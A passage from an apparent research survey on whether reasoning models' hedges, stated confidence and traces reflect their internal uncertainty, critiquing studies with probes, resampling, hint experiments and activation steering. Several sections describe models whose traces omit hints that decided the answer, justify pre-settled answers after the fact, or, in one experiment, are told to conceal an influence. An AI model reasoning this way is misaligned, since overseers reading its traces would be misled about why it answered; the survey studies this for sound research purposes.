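Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models use the words consistently. They gave each model a random number, asked for a word or phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that phrase represents. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Llama3-8B missed by 27.7 points, which is worse than always replying 50 (an average miss of 25). So a small model's "likely" may be a poor guide to the number it stands for. Because the researchers supplied the numbers, the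 test doesn't show whether a model chooses hedges that match its own uncertainty.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a larger table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. When a response contained several expressions, they averaged the ratings, because listeners tend to do the same. They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such expressions while reasoning, then tested whether the human ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The ratings did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, and worse than chance for GPT-4o on GSM8K. Duan and colleagues also found that models often use "possible" to convey much less uncertainty than people do, which fits the gap between 51 and 37.

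Averaging can go wrong when the expressions refer to different claims. For example, with values of 0.21 for "unlikely" and 0.92 for "almost certain", the sentence "B is unlikely, so it's almost certain to be A" averages about 0.57, although both parts express confidence in A.

Duan and colleagues then replace the human values with ones fitted to each model's results. If answers marked "likely" turn out to be right 55% of the time, the value of "likely" moves towards 0.55. This can help predict errors, but the fitted values no longer describe what the words mean to a reader, so they can't be used to test whether a model's wording matches its confidence.

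### Doubt about a step and doubt about the answer

A hedge in a trace can concern the method ("Maybe I should try substitution"), one calculation ("wait, is that 54 or 56?"), or the answer ("I'm not sure it's 42"). Confidence in the steps can differ greatly from confidence in the answer. If an answer depends on ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. A model could therefore express confidence at every step even though its answer has a substantial chance of being wrong. It could also express doubt about a calculation, repeat it, and end up more confident than before.

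Anyone scoring hedges by hand can record what each hedge is about and whether later text resolves it. Only unresolved doubts about the answer should be compared with the final-answer probability. A hedge about a calculation should be compared with a measure of confidence in that calculation.

Some services return only a summary of the trace, which may leave out hedges or reword them. Pandey and colleagues received summaries from the commercial services for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found no hedges in 35% of these summaries, compared with 18% of full traces from four open-weight models. Summarising may not be the only reason for the difference, since the share of summaries without hedges was 53% for Claude and 1% for Gemini. Developers can change what their services return, so researchers should check a service's current documentation before they count hedges.

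### Scoring the match between wording and confidence

Gani and colleagues study faithful calibration, which is the match between how sure a model sounds and how sure it is internally. They give each step s a decisiveness D(s) and an internal confidence C(s), both between 0 and 1, and score the match as

F(s) = 1 − |D(s) − C(s)|

For example, the step "So it's probably 42" might have a decisiveness of 0.69. If the internal confidence is 0.90, the score is 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. The score would be the same whether or not 42 is correct.

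They estimate internal confidence in three ways. The first is DeepConf's token confidence, averaged over the step, divided by 8 and capped at 1.

The second, called Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC), starts from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. It uses the model's activations to select the tokens most related to the previous step, and averages their probabilities. The new confidence is 0.4 times this average plus 0.6 times the running confidence from earlier steps. If the running confidence is 0.9 and a new step averages 0.5, the new confidence is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. When the wording suddenly turns doubtful, this measure therefore reflects only part of the change at that step.

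The third estimator uses resampling. The researchers restart the model just before the step and generate ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. A small language model then judges whether each continuation is consistent with the original step, and the confidence is the share that are. To limit computation, they do this for at most 20 steps per trace.

A trace's score is the average over its steps. To score a whole dataset, the researchers sort the traces by average confidence and divide them into groups of equal size. They then average the groups' scores, weighting each group by the range of confidence it covers so that a large number of traces with nearly the same confidence doesn't dominate the result. Suppose there are two groups, one covering confidences from 0.5 to 0.8 with a score of 0.6, and the other covering 0.8 to 0.9 with a score of 0.9. The plain average is 0.75, but the weighted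 average is (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.4 = 0.675.

The study covers seven models and five datasets: competition maths (AIME), graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA), Humanity's Last Exam, legal reasoning (LegalBench) and reasoning about short stories (MuSR). Only QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 have full results on all five datasets. The table gives their averages.

| Model | Decisiveness | Score with token confidence | Score with RCC | Score with resampling |
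|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.717 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.734 | 0.674 |

Gani and colleagues describe this as moderate faithfulness, but the scores are hard to judge without a baseline. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 would score 0.667 on average, about the same as both models' scores with resampling. The score measures how close a model's expressed confidence is to its internal confidence, so a model can score higher without hedging more when it is less confident. For example, if its internal confidence were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and every step sounded 0.75 sure, it would score 0.875.

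Rank correlations are a better test of that question. Across traces, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.631 with token confidence but only 0.104 with resampling. Across individual steps, the correlations were 0.445 for token confidence, 0.210 for RCC and 0.163 for resampling. The wording therefore follows token confidence fairly well and the other measures weakly. Gani and colleagues attribute the stronger link to token confidence tracking the surface form of the text. Tentative sentences may leave more choice about the next word than calculations do.

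Resampling instead measures whether the model would repeat a step. On one story question about where a character would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B gave the wrong answer after three steps with a resampling confidence of 1.0, while DeepSeek-R1-8B gave the right answer after 147 steps with a resampling confidence of 0.535. Resampling confidence can also be low when a model has two good methods. If it picks each method half the time, about half of the continuations will match the original step, even if both methods always lead to the same answer.

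### How reasoning training changes the wording

Gani and colleagues studied how reasoning training affects faithfulness by comparing two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. This is distillation, so the comparison doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Each cell in the table gives the values before and after training.

| Model and dataset | Decisiveness | RCC | Token confidence | Score with RCC |
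|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 | 0.819 → 0.694 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 | 0.821 → 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 | 0.914 → 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 | 0.884 → 0.642 |

The clearest case is Llama on SuperGPQA, where decisiveness fell from 0.804 to 0.463 while RCC rose from 0.841 to 0.888. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution accurately reflect their internal uncertainty.

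Decisiveness falls by a large amount in all four rows. The conclusion about faithfulness is weaker because it depends on how the researchers put wording and confidence on the same scale. They divided token confidence by 8, a number they chose after looking at its range in early tests. If they had divided by 10, Llama's average token confidence on SuperGPQA would have been about 0.59 before training and 0.63 after. Its distance from decisiveness would have shrunk from 0.21 to 0.17, so training would appear to have improved the match. This calculation uses only the averages and ignores the cap at 1, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the divisor. RCC doesn't use a divisor, but there is no reason an average token probability of 0.888 should correspond to text that sounds 0.888 sure.

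Confidence in a step's wording is also different from confidence in the answer. A model trained on traces full of "wait, let me check that" learns to predict the phrase, so its tokens become more probable where the text sounds least sure. This effect alone could keep token-based confidence high while decisiveness falls, even if the model had become less sure of its answers. Researchers could test for this by sampling several full answers to each question before and after training, and comparing how often the answers within each set agree.

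The content of the traces changed too. On SuperGPQA, Llama's median response grew from about 800 tokens to 7,300, so the later average includes much more exploration. The passage stating the answer might sound as sure as before. Gani and colleagues also don't report accuracy for this comparison, so we can't tell whether the extra caution was justified. The larger QwQ-32B got only 47% of these questions right, so less confident wording may well be appropriate for a smaller model.

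DeepSeek-R1-8B and Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern. Both were built from the same base, but only DeepSeek-R1-8B was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. It used more decisive wording than Qwen3-8B and had lower token confidence, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.785, compared with 0.546 for Qwen3-8B. Training on these traces therefore doesn't always widen the gap between wording and confidence.

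Prompting made little difference. When Gani and colleagues told the models to express their confidence faithfully, the scores changed by about zero on average.

### Confidence before and after a hesitation

Yang and colleagues compared hedges with the model's confidence in its answer instead of in each step. They used Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which answers questions about images, and VL-Calibration-4B, a version trained to give better-calibrated confidence ratings. At least one hesitation phrase appeared in 22.5% of traces from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and 57.2% of traces from VL-Calibration-4B.

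They cut the trace just before each hesitation, and again at the end of the sentence that contained it. At both cuts they supplied the model's original answer and read the probabilities of the ratings from 0 to 10. From these they calculated an average rating, rescaled to 0–1. If hesitation reflected a loss of confidence, the second value should usually be lower.

Confidence before and after a hesitation differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases in the base model and in 49.0% after calibration training. Confidence did not systematically fall in either model. Calibration training thus made confidence change more often around a hesitation, but not in a consistent direction.

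The test always measures confidence in the final answer, which helps explain the lack of a systematic fall. If the model writes "wait, I made a mistake" and switches to the final answer, its confidence in that answer should rise. Such rises could cancel out falls in cases where the model doubted the answer it eventually gave. The second cut also often comes too early to show an effect, because a sentence such as "Let me recheck" comes before the result of the check. Even so, most of the base model's hesitations had little effect on its stated confidence, which hardly moved in either direction in more than three-quarters of cases.

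Yang and colleagues also tested whether the rating depends on the trace at all, a property they call trajectory grounding. In one experiment they used a mask to stop the model from drawing on the trace when it rated its confidence, while leaving the answer visible. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of the trace, then rose again when they hid all of it. Their first grounding score is

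TGS-self = average confidence with the trace visible − average confidence with the trace hidden

The second score, TGS-pair, is the average amount by which confidence is higher for a good trace than for a flawed one. The flaw is a wrong detail about the image, an error in the reasoning, or a wrong answer. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks, before and after calibration training.

| Model size | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
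|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.432 → 0.116 | 0.537 → 0.764 | 0.043 → −0.012 | 0.059 → 0.053 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.402 → 0.081 | 0.561 → 0.768 | 0.079 → −0.018 | 0.084 → 0.065 |

Calibration training greatly improved the usual scores but didn't improve either grounding score. Yang and colleagues interpret a TGS-self near zero as a sign that confidence doesn't depend on the trace, but a model whose confidence does depend on it could also score zero. Suppose a model rates every answer 0.6 when it can't see the trace, but rates right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3 when it can. If half of its answers are right, the changes cancel and TGS-self is zero.

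TGS-pair doesn't have this problem, because the researchers know which trace should get the higher rating. On average, the models rated good traces less than one point higher than flawed ones on the ten-point scale. This may be partly because the flaws were small. The edits to the reasoning changed a median of 1.3% of the words, and a separate 8-billion-parameter model identified the flawed trace in only 72% of those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

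These results come from small vision-language models prompted to think, so they may not apply to larger, text-based reasoning models. In Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, stated confidence did depend on the hedges in the trace.

### Doubt that the answer leaves out

A model can also express doubt in its trace and then answer as if it had none. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests this with 1,404 pairs of questions about videos of simulated physical events. In each pair, only one question can be answered from the video. In the other, a wall may hide a collision, the video may stop before a die lands, or the question may ask about an object that doesn't exist. A model should answer the answerable question and say that it can't answer the other.

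The researchers examined about 100 failures from each of several models, counting any definite answer to an unanswerable question as a failure. In the three models with reasoning traces, 17% to 24% of failures had doubt in the trace that was missing from the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the traces, and its labels for doubt agreed well with those of two human annotators (F1 score 0.91).

This range does not show how often models suppress doubt, because the sample contains only failures and leaves out traces where doubt led the model to decline the question. A model that expressed doubt on 100 unanswerable questions would have suppressed it 20% of the time if it declined 80 of them, but 80% of the time if it declined only 20. The share of failures with doubt could be the same in both cases.

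Comparing models with and without thinking gives some information about the effect of doubt in the trace. Thinking raised the share of unanswerable questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined by 4 to 13 percentage points. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL declined fewer than the ordinary version on all four sets of questions, with rates of 71.7% and 82.3% respectively on one set. Pramono and colleagues say Qwen3-VL expresses the most doubt in its traces and acts on it the least. Its doubt rate was 24%, compared with 20% for Gemini, but with samples of about 100 that difference could easily be chance. The two rates also may not be comparable if the Gemini service returned summaries of the traces, as it did for Pandey and colleagues.

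A model can also give a definite answer while still in doubt. The standard prompt didn't mention declining, so a model may have given its best guess because the question seemed to require an answer. When the prompt told models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 83% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%, while its accuracy on answerable ones stayed at 72%. So for at least some of the unanswerable questions, the model could recognize that the evidence was insufficient but answered anyway under the standard prompt.

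### When hedges predict mistakes

The studies so far suggest that hedges are a poor guide to a model's confidence, but Pandey and colleagues found that they predict mistakes quite well. For a trace with h hedges and v verification phrases, they define the hedge-to-verify ratio as

HVR = h / (v + 1)

The ratio is the number of hedges divided by the number of verification phrases plus 1, which avoids division by zero. A trace with six hedges has a ratio of 2 if it has two verification phrases, and 1 if it has five. A trace without hedges has a ratio of 0.

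Seven reasoning models gave 5,455 answers across three multiple-choice benchmarks. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of the answers that followed them were correct. Accuracy across all answers was about 80%, which implies that traces with hedges led to correct answers about 75% of the time. An answer is therefore more likely to be correct when its trace has no hedges, but most answers that follow hedges are also correct.

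The researchers checked the 54 hedge-free answers that the benchmarks marked wrong and concluded that only eight were clear mistakes. The rest involved grading errors or ambiguous questions. Counting only those eight as wrong would raise the accuracy of hedge-free answers to 99.4%. But the researchers didn't check the hedge-free answers marked correct or any of the answers that followed hedges, so the corrected figure can't be compared with the accuracy of answers that followed hedges.

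They also combine the ratio with the model's stated confidence into a score they call SELFDOUBT. For each of the two, they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, then they reverse the sign of the ratio and add the results. The table compares SELFDOUBT's average AUROC with that of other signals, including semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread across different meanings.

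| Signal | Runs per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 1 | 0.696 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.741 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.745 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 1 | 0.751 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 1 | 0.775 |
| SELFDOUBT | 1 | 0.790 |

The ratio did about as well as stated confidence, and combining them worked better than using either alone. SELFDOUBT was significantly better than semantic entropy with a tenth of the compute, but its advantage over trace length combined with stated confidence wasn't statistically significant. Harder questions typically produce longer traces, which have more room for hedges, so the ratio may partly measure difficulty.

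### Why a useful warning sign is not a probability

If a model hedges more on hard questions, its hedges can predict errors even when they carry no information about any particular attempt. Suppose a model hedges on 20% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones, and answers 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones correctly. Within each group, hedging is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The table shows the results for 100 easy and 100 hard questions.

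| Questions | Right answers with hedges | Right answers without hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| Hard | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| All | 58 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Over the 200 questions, answers without hedges are right 82% of the time and those with hedges only 58%. Hedges predict whether an answer is right with an AUROC of 0.64, so they would help someone decide which answers to check. But 58% is the wrong probability for any single hedged answer, because accuracy also depends on how hard the question is. The model still has a 90% chance of being right on an easy question when it hedges, and a 50% chance on a hard one when it doesn't.

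In results from Gani and colleagues, the decisiveness of QwQ-32B's wording was a poor guide to its accuracy. The model got 87% of the AIME problems right, with an average decisiveness of 0.753. On Humanity's Last Exam it got 11% right, but its decisiveness fell only to 0.545, far too little to match the drop in accuracy. On the story questions in MuSR it got 65% right, with a decisiveness of 0.541, almost the same as on the exam.

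Models also differ in how much they hedge. Pandey and colleagues found that 4% of the full traces from Qwen3 4B contained no hedges, compared with 30% of those from GPT-OSS-20B. A single "maybe" therefore probably means something different in each model. Converting hedges into a probability requires labelled answers from the same model on similar questions.

Hedges may also reflect uncertainty from earlier in the trace, before the final-answer probability is measured. In the example where 60 of 100 traces end in A and 40 in B, every trace could contain several hedges and still end with a final-answer probability of 0.99. The hedges would be consistent with the 60% resampled probability of A at the start of the trace, and would seem unfaithful only when compared with the 0.99 at the end.

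Researchers can test how much hedges indicate beyond the difficulty of the question by comparing right and wrong traces of similar length on the same question, much as Mallappa did for token confidence. If the wrong traces contain more hedges, then hedges help predict whether a particular attempt is right.

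## Checking whether the trace hides an answer already settled

Hedges can reveal a model's uncertainty about its answer only if the trace reflects how the model reached that answer. A trace that does not is called unfaithful. Both faithful and unfaithful traces can end in right or wrong answers.

Unfaithful reasoning takes at least three forms, and each distorts an estimate of the model's confidence differently. In the first, something in the prompt, such as a hint from a supposed expert, changes the answer but is never mentioned in the trace. Any doubt in the trace then concerns reasons that didn't decide the answer. In the second, the model already favours an answer when it starts writing, and the trace justifies that answer. This can make the answer sound well supported, even though the model might have justified a different starting answer just as well. In the third, the model settles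 on an answer early but keeps writing as if it were still deciding, so the trace suggests less confidence than the model has.

Jia and colleagues set out three conditions that help separate these forms. A trace C is sufficient if a reader can predict the answer A from it, meaning that the entropy H(A | C) is low. It is complete if the prompt P adds almost nothing to that prediction, meaning that the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer. An unmentioned hint makes the trace incomplete. A justification written after the choice may be sufficient and complete, but it isn't necessary. In continued deliberation, only the text after the model has settled on an answer is unnecessary. A trace can meet any one of these conditions without the others, so no single test detects every form.

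### Comparing the activations with the text

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for continued deliberation in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and from GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions are harder. At points throughout each trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

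- An attention probe read the model's activations up to that point.
- A forced answer made the model choose an option at once.
- A reader model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text so far and named the option the model seemed to be choosing, or replied "N/A".

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token's activations. The best one predicted R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux with 88% accuracy, averaged over all points in the trace. A probe that read a single token at a time reached only 32%, so the information about the answer was probably concentrated in certain tokens. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, about the same as guessing, which suggests the successful probe wasn't computing the answers itself.

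On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the reader model reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured this difference by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and averaging the difference in slope between two curves. A value near 0 means that further text improves the reader model's accuracy about as much as the probe's.

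| Model and benchmark | Probe against reader model | Forced answer against reader model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the difference almost disappears on the harder questions. For GPT-OSS, it only falls by about half.

Because the measure compares slopes, it can miss a constant gap. If the probe's accuracy rose from 50% to 90% while the reader model's rose from 10% to 50%, the score would be 0 despite a constant 40-point gap, so the accuracy curves matter as much as the score. Gemini was also instructed to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, while the probe always had to choose an option. Some of the early gap on MMLU-Redux may reflect this difference, although it can't explain why the gap was so much smaller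 on GPQA-Diamond.

In smaller models distilled from R1, the probes predicted the final answer less well at the start of the trace, and the gap between probe and reader model was narrower. A small model may have to work through the options on a question that a large model can answer from memory.

### Predicting the answer is not predicting whether it is right

The probe predicts what the model will answer, not whether that answer is correct. Suppose the probe gives one option 95% on each of 100 questions, and the model then chooses that option on 95 of them. The probe is perfectly calibrated about the model's behaviour. But if the model gets 70 of the questions right, the probe's options are correct on between 65 and 75 of them, so 95% overstates their chance of being correct by at least 20 points.

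A model can still change its answer after a probe reaches high confidence. In one example from Boppana and colleagues, R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first favoured the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and reached 90% confidence after the model had gone through the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe's prediction both changed, so stopping at 90% would have returned the wrong answer.

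On easy questions, though, stopping early usually reduces accuracy only slightly. When the researchers ended R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux as soon as the probe reached 95%, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

A probe may also pick up the next option the model will mention rather than its decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on synthetic puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved step by step with its thinking mode off. They looked at points where the model was about to name a wrong option and hadn't yet named the right one. From the activations just before the option was named, one probe predicted which option would appear with 96.6% accuracy. Another probe, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was 22.1% accurate, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

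This probably doesn't explain the MMLU-Redux results. Han and colleagues found that the final answer was much easier to predict than the next option mentioned. They used Qwen3-8B with thinking on, MMLU questions, and a probe that read the whole prefix. The model, questions, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments, so we can't tell which of these reversed the result. Anyone training a probe on a new model should test it against both targets.

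### Turning points in confident traces

A model's expressions of doubt are misleading if its answer is already settled. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to mark the steps where R1 backtracked, expressed a sudden realisation or questioned its earlier reasoning. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout, which were 215 of 522 on MMLU-Redux.

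These high-confidence traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Boppana and colleagues conclude that turning points are genuine when they appear, and say they occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's output.

The figures support a weaker claim. R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that the high-confidence traces, in which the probe's confidence never fell very low, contained about 28% of the steps and 15% of the turning points. Question difficulty could also explain part of the difference, because an easy question is likely to produce both high probe confidence and few corrections.

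The evidence on timing is mixed. The researchers looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's top answer, then checked the next ten steps for turning points. In R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after such a change as elsewhere, but the link didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, turning points sometimes seemed to come before the change in the probe. The results also depended heavily on the number of steps and size of change chosen. A "wait" therefore makes it somewhat more likely that the model was uncertain at some point in the trace, but it doesn't show when the model changed its mind.

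The wording of a trace can misleadingly suggest a long period of indecision. In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, and the probe gave option B a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's estimate did not change.

### How much of the text is unnecessary

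In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the delay between a model committing to an answer and writing it. They tested nine open-weight models, including five ordinary instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families and three distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used the logit lens, which turns the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

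Of the mismatches that Li and colleagues' detectors flagged, 58.0% were steps where the answer's probability barely changed. They interpret these steps as text written after the model had settled on an answer. But on a question with four options, a probability of 0.3 is only weak evidence that the model has settled, since guessing gives 0.25. The measure also tracks the probability of the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model has settled on a wrong one.

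Their editing experiment gives stronger evidence that these steps were unnecessary. Replacing the text of flagged steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Accuracy was also 7.8 points higher when the trace was cut at a flagged step than at a random step. That comparison is less convincing because steps written after the model has settled will tend to come later, when more of the useful reasoning is already written.

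### Arguments written after the choice

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that were present before any reasoning. They gave five instruction-tuned models four kinds of yes-or-no question and trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on anachronisms, social judgements and the plausibility of sports statements, and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average on logical deduction, and by almost as much on the sports statements.

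High predictability alone doesn't show that the answer is already settled. If a model nearly always identifies anachronisms correctly, a probe that detects an anachronism will also predict the answer. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often flipped the answer, and did so more often than equally strong pushes in random directions. Some of the resulting traces contained false claims that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct facts but ended with a conclusion that didn't follow.

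The researchers applied the push at every token of the trace, so it may have produced the false premise, which may then have led to the wrong answer. In a simpler and more direct test, they took questions the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed.

When the researchers replaced the same models' reasoning with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. A model can therefore have an answer ready before it writes and still follow the trace when the two conflict. In the one reasoning model they tested, pushing the activations in either kind of direction rarely changed the answer, so their evidence mainly concerns non-reasoning models.

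Such justifications may be one source of the repeated mistakes that agreement between samples can't reveal. If ten runs start out biased toward the same answer and each produces an argument for it, the ten arguments aren't independent checks.

### Hints the trace doesn't mention

Hint experiments test whether something the trace doesn't mention influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that biased prompts changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations, and Lanham and colleagues cut and corrupted reasoning to see whether the answer depended on it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time in those tests, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left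 out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each kind of hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong option, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second method searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to three other judge models.

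| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

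According to Claude, the models acknowledged influential hints 69.7% of the time overall, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A phrase search gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most about the professor hint, probably because the phrase search accepts any mention of an expert's opinion, even if the trace then gives a different reason for the answer.

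Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier 39%, but used more explicit hints and a different judging procedure, and the online service may have updated the model. These figures therefore don't show that models became more open between 2025 and 2026. Jia and colleagues found large differences between models on the same test. Four judge models rated 89.4% of hint-driven answers from Qwen3-8B as openly acknowledging the hint, compared with 54.3% from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

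Young's test also lacks a control for answers that would have changed anyway. When a model is nearly undecided, adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt might change its answer, sometimes to the option in the hint. In those cases, the hint's content would not have influenced the answer, so a trace that didn't mention the hint would not be leaving out a reason for the answer. Adding neutral text of similar length in place of the hint would show how often this happens.

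A rough keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, anyone looking for hidden influences should read the trace as well as the answer.

### How a hidden hint distorts stated doubt

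Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question in 60% of runs. Someone adds that a professor believes the answer is C, and the model now answers C in 90% of runs. In one of the runs where it answers C, the trace doesn't mention the professor. The model compares two reaction mechanisms, hedges about one, and gives C with a stated confidence of 60%.

The professor's opinion decided the answer, so the chance that C is right depends mostly on how reliable such opinions are, though a reader would take the 60% as the chance that the chemistry is right. If the model adopts the professor's answer on 100 questions, it will get 90 right if the professors are right 90% of the time, and none if every hint is wrong, as in Young's experiment. The traces could contain the same hedges and the same 60% in both cases.

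Removing the hint and resampling shows the hint's influence, since B then leads again. Resampling with the hint in place doesn't show it, because every run includes the same hint and 90% of them still choose C. Checking the chemistry more carefully might reveal a bad argument, but not why the model chose C.

### Faithfulness and uncertainty

Unfaithful answers may differ from faithful ones in how uncertain the model is. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested this in five instruction-tuned models on two sets of maths problems and one set of questions that require several facts. They used another language model to work out which earlier steps each answer logically needed. They then split the answer's dependence on the reasoning into D₂, the part explained by the needed steps, and D₁, the additional part that came from all the other steps. Their score for the answer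 is

Unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

The score is 0 if the model relies only on the steps that support the answer. When Qwen3-30B was given its own earlier answer, told that an expert agreed with it, and instructed not to mention this, its average score on the MATH problems rose from 0.031 to 0.050. The measure therefore responds to a hidden influence, though the change is small.

Answers with higher scores tended to have higher entropy, with rank correlations from 0.330 to 0.796 across models and datasets. Unfaithfulness over the whole trace had no clear relationship with the answer's entropy. Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was correct. High uncertainty in the answer may therefore be a sign that the visible argument leaves something out, but it doesn't imply that the answer is wrong.

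Part of the correlation may come from the measurement. When the needed steps alone make an answer nearly certain, the other steps have little room to change its probability, so D₁ will be small. Jia and colleagues found that a related measure, based on masking the prompt, depended strongly on the answer's entropy and became hard to interpret for nearly certain answers. Liu and colleagues also didn't test reasoning models, whose final-answer probabilities are often close to 1. The correlation could be weaker in those models because there is so little entropy to explain.

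Stated confidence may contain some information that the argument doesn't. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), eight models saw documents that contradicted a known fact, such as the name of a film's director. Each model reasoned, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered. Under one prompt, the model answered the question before seeing the document, and under another, it saw the document with an instruction to rely on its own knowledge.

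In the 71 cases where a model gave opposite answers under the two prompts, the average similarity between its two pieces of reasoning was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions. Jeripity Venkata describes this as keeping 96% of the similarity. But the measure compares overall meaning, and two arguments can share nearly every fact while differing in the sentence that decides the answer. The prompts also gave the models different instructions, so a model could reasonably reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

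For obscure facts, confidence ratings were slightly higher when the model had known the correct answer before seeing the document. The correlation was 0.134, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in the ratings. Models with lower ratings were also more likely to accept the document's claim. This signal is real but far too weak to determine whether a particular answer came from the model's own knowledge.

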